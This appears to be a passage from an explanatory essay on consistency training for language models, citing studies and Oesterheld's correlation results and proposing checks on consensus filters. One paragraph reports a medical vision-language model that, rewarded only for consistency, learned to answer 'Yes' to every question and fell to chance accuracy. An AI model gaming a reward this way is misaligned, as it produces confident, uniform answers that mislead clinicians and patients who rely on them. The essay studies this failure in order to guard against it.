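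Training on the majority answer helped greatly on HellaSwag but made the model slightly more consistent and slightly less accurate on WSC and WiC. Hejabi and colleagues explain that the consensus was unreliable where the original model was weak. On ANLI R3, agreement rose by 16 points and F1 by only 5, which means that much of the added agreement came without better answers.

*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case. When the researchers rewarded only consistency, the model learned to answer "Yes" to every question about a medical image, and its accuracy fell to chance. They prevented this by also training the model on correct answers, but a developer without an answer key can't do that.

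Consistency training can raise accuracy if the model has outside evidence. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) trained a model that looks up documents before answering. Rewarding agreement across paraphrases, without an answer key, made it more accurate on the trivia test TriviaQA. The researchers say this happened because different wordings retrieve different documents, and an invented answer is unlikely to recur across them. They also limited how far training could move the model from its starting point, to prevent a collapse, but some answers still became consistently wrong.

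Philosophy has few agreed answers to train on, so a reward for consistency would be especially useful there. In an experiment reposted on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, Caspar Oesterheld tested whether models that give consistent ratings also reason well about conceptual questions. The models scored critiques from a dataset called LMCA, and Oesterheld measured how often they ranked pairs of critiques wrongly. They also scored 398 rewrites with slightly different wording, 20 to 40 times each. For a critique and its rewrite, inconsistency was

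(difference between the average scores)² − (variance of the first set of scores + variance of the second) / *n*

where *n* is the number of scores for each wording. The subtraction removes the difference that random variation would produce. Oesterheld then divided by the variance of the model's scores across the whole dataset, because a model could otherwise look consistent by giving everything the same score. The table shows how closely inconsistency tracked ranking errors, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

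| What Oesterheld varied | Number tested | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 32 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 Nano's prompt and randomness setting | 116 | 0.24 |
| Claude Haiku 3's prompt and randomness setting | 105 | 0.03 |

A correlation of 0.38 means consistency accounts for about 14% of the variation in ranking errors across models. The first row leaves out one extremely inconsistent model, and including it lowers the correlation to 0.19. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, was among the most consistent.

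The GPT-5 Nano result is the most relevant to training because choosing the prompts that make a model most consistent is a crude way of training it for consistency. Those prompts would tend to be only slightly better than average. A panel's stable verdict on a philosophical question is therefore weak evidence that the panel has reasoned well. The Haiku 3 data are incomplete because the model went out of service.

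### Can the filter still work?

One reply to the objection is to test with kinds of rewording that were not used in training. Hejabi and colleagues' results are evidence against relying on new templates alone. When they trained on five or ten templates and tested on five others, agreement generally rose on the unseen templates too. It also rose across tasks, in 64 of 80 combinations of training task and test task.

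A more radical rewording, such as translation, might work better, but training may come to cover that too. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) extends consistency training to several languages. There is little evidence about how far the effect of this training carries over to very different kinds of rewriting. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a model on 19 kinds of logical rewriting and tested it on 12 others. Two training runs did not establish a consistent improvement, and the reward in the main version in effect favoured only correct answers.

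The follow-up test that states one convention and then a rival is a better choice. Developers have good reason to train a model to ignore the order of the options, but not to ignore a definition in the question. Consistency training should therefore not change how the model responds to definitions. If it does, developers can detect the problem by asking questions with known conventions.

Developers could also run the rewording test on a version of each model saved before consistency training. If the old version chose Luigi's and Fabio's about equally often and the new one always chooses Luigi's, the new consistency isn't evidence that Luigi's is the right answer. Outsiders can make this comparison only if the developer releases the earlier version. The results are also harder to interpret on difficult factual questions, because the earlier model's answers may have varied because it didn't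 know the right one, and the later model may have learned it. The developer can compare the two versions on questions with an answer key to estimate how often the later model learned the answer and how often it only became more consistent.

People should also review a random sample of the consensuses that pass the filter, since reviewing only the rejected ones would miss any errors that got through. If a reviewer checks 100 sampled consensuses and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3%. For questions that may have no right answer, the reviewer can record whether a different answer would have been just as good.
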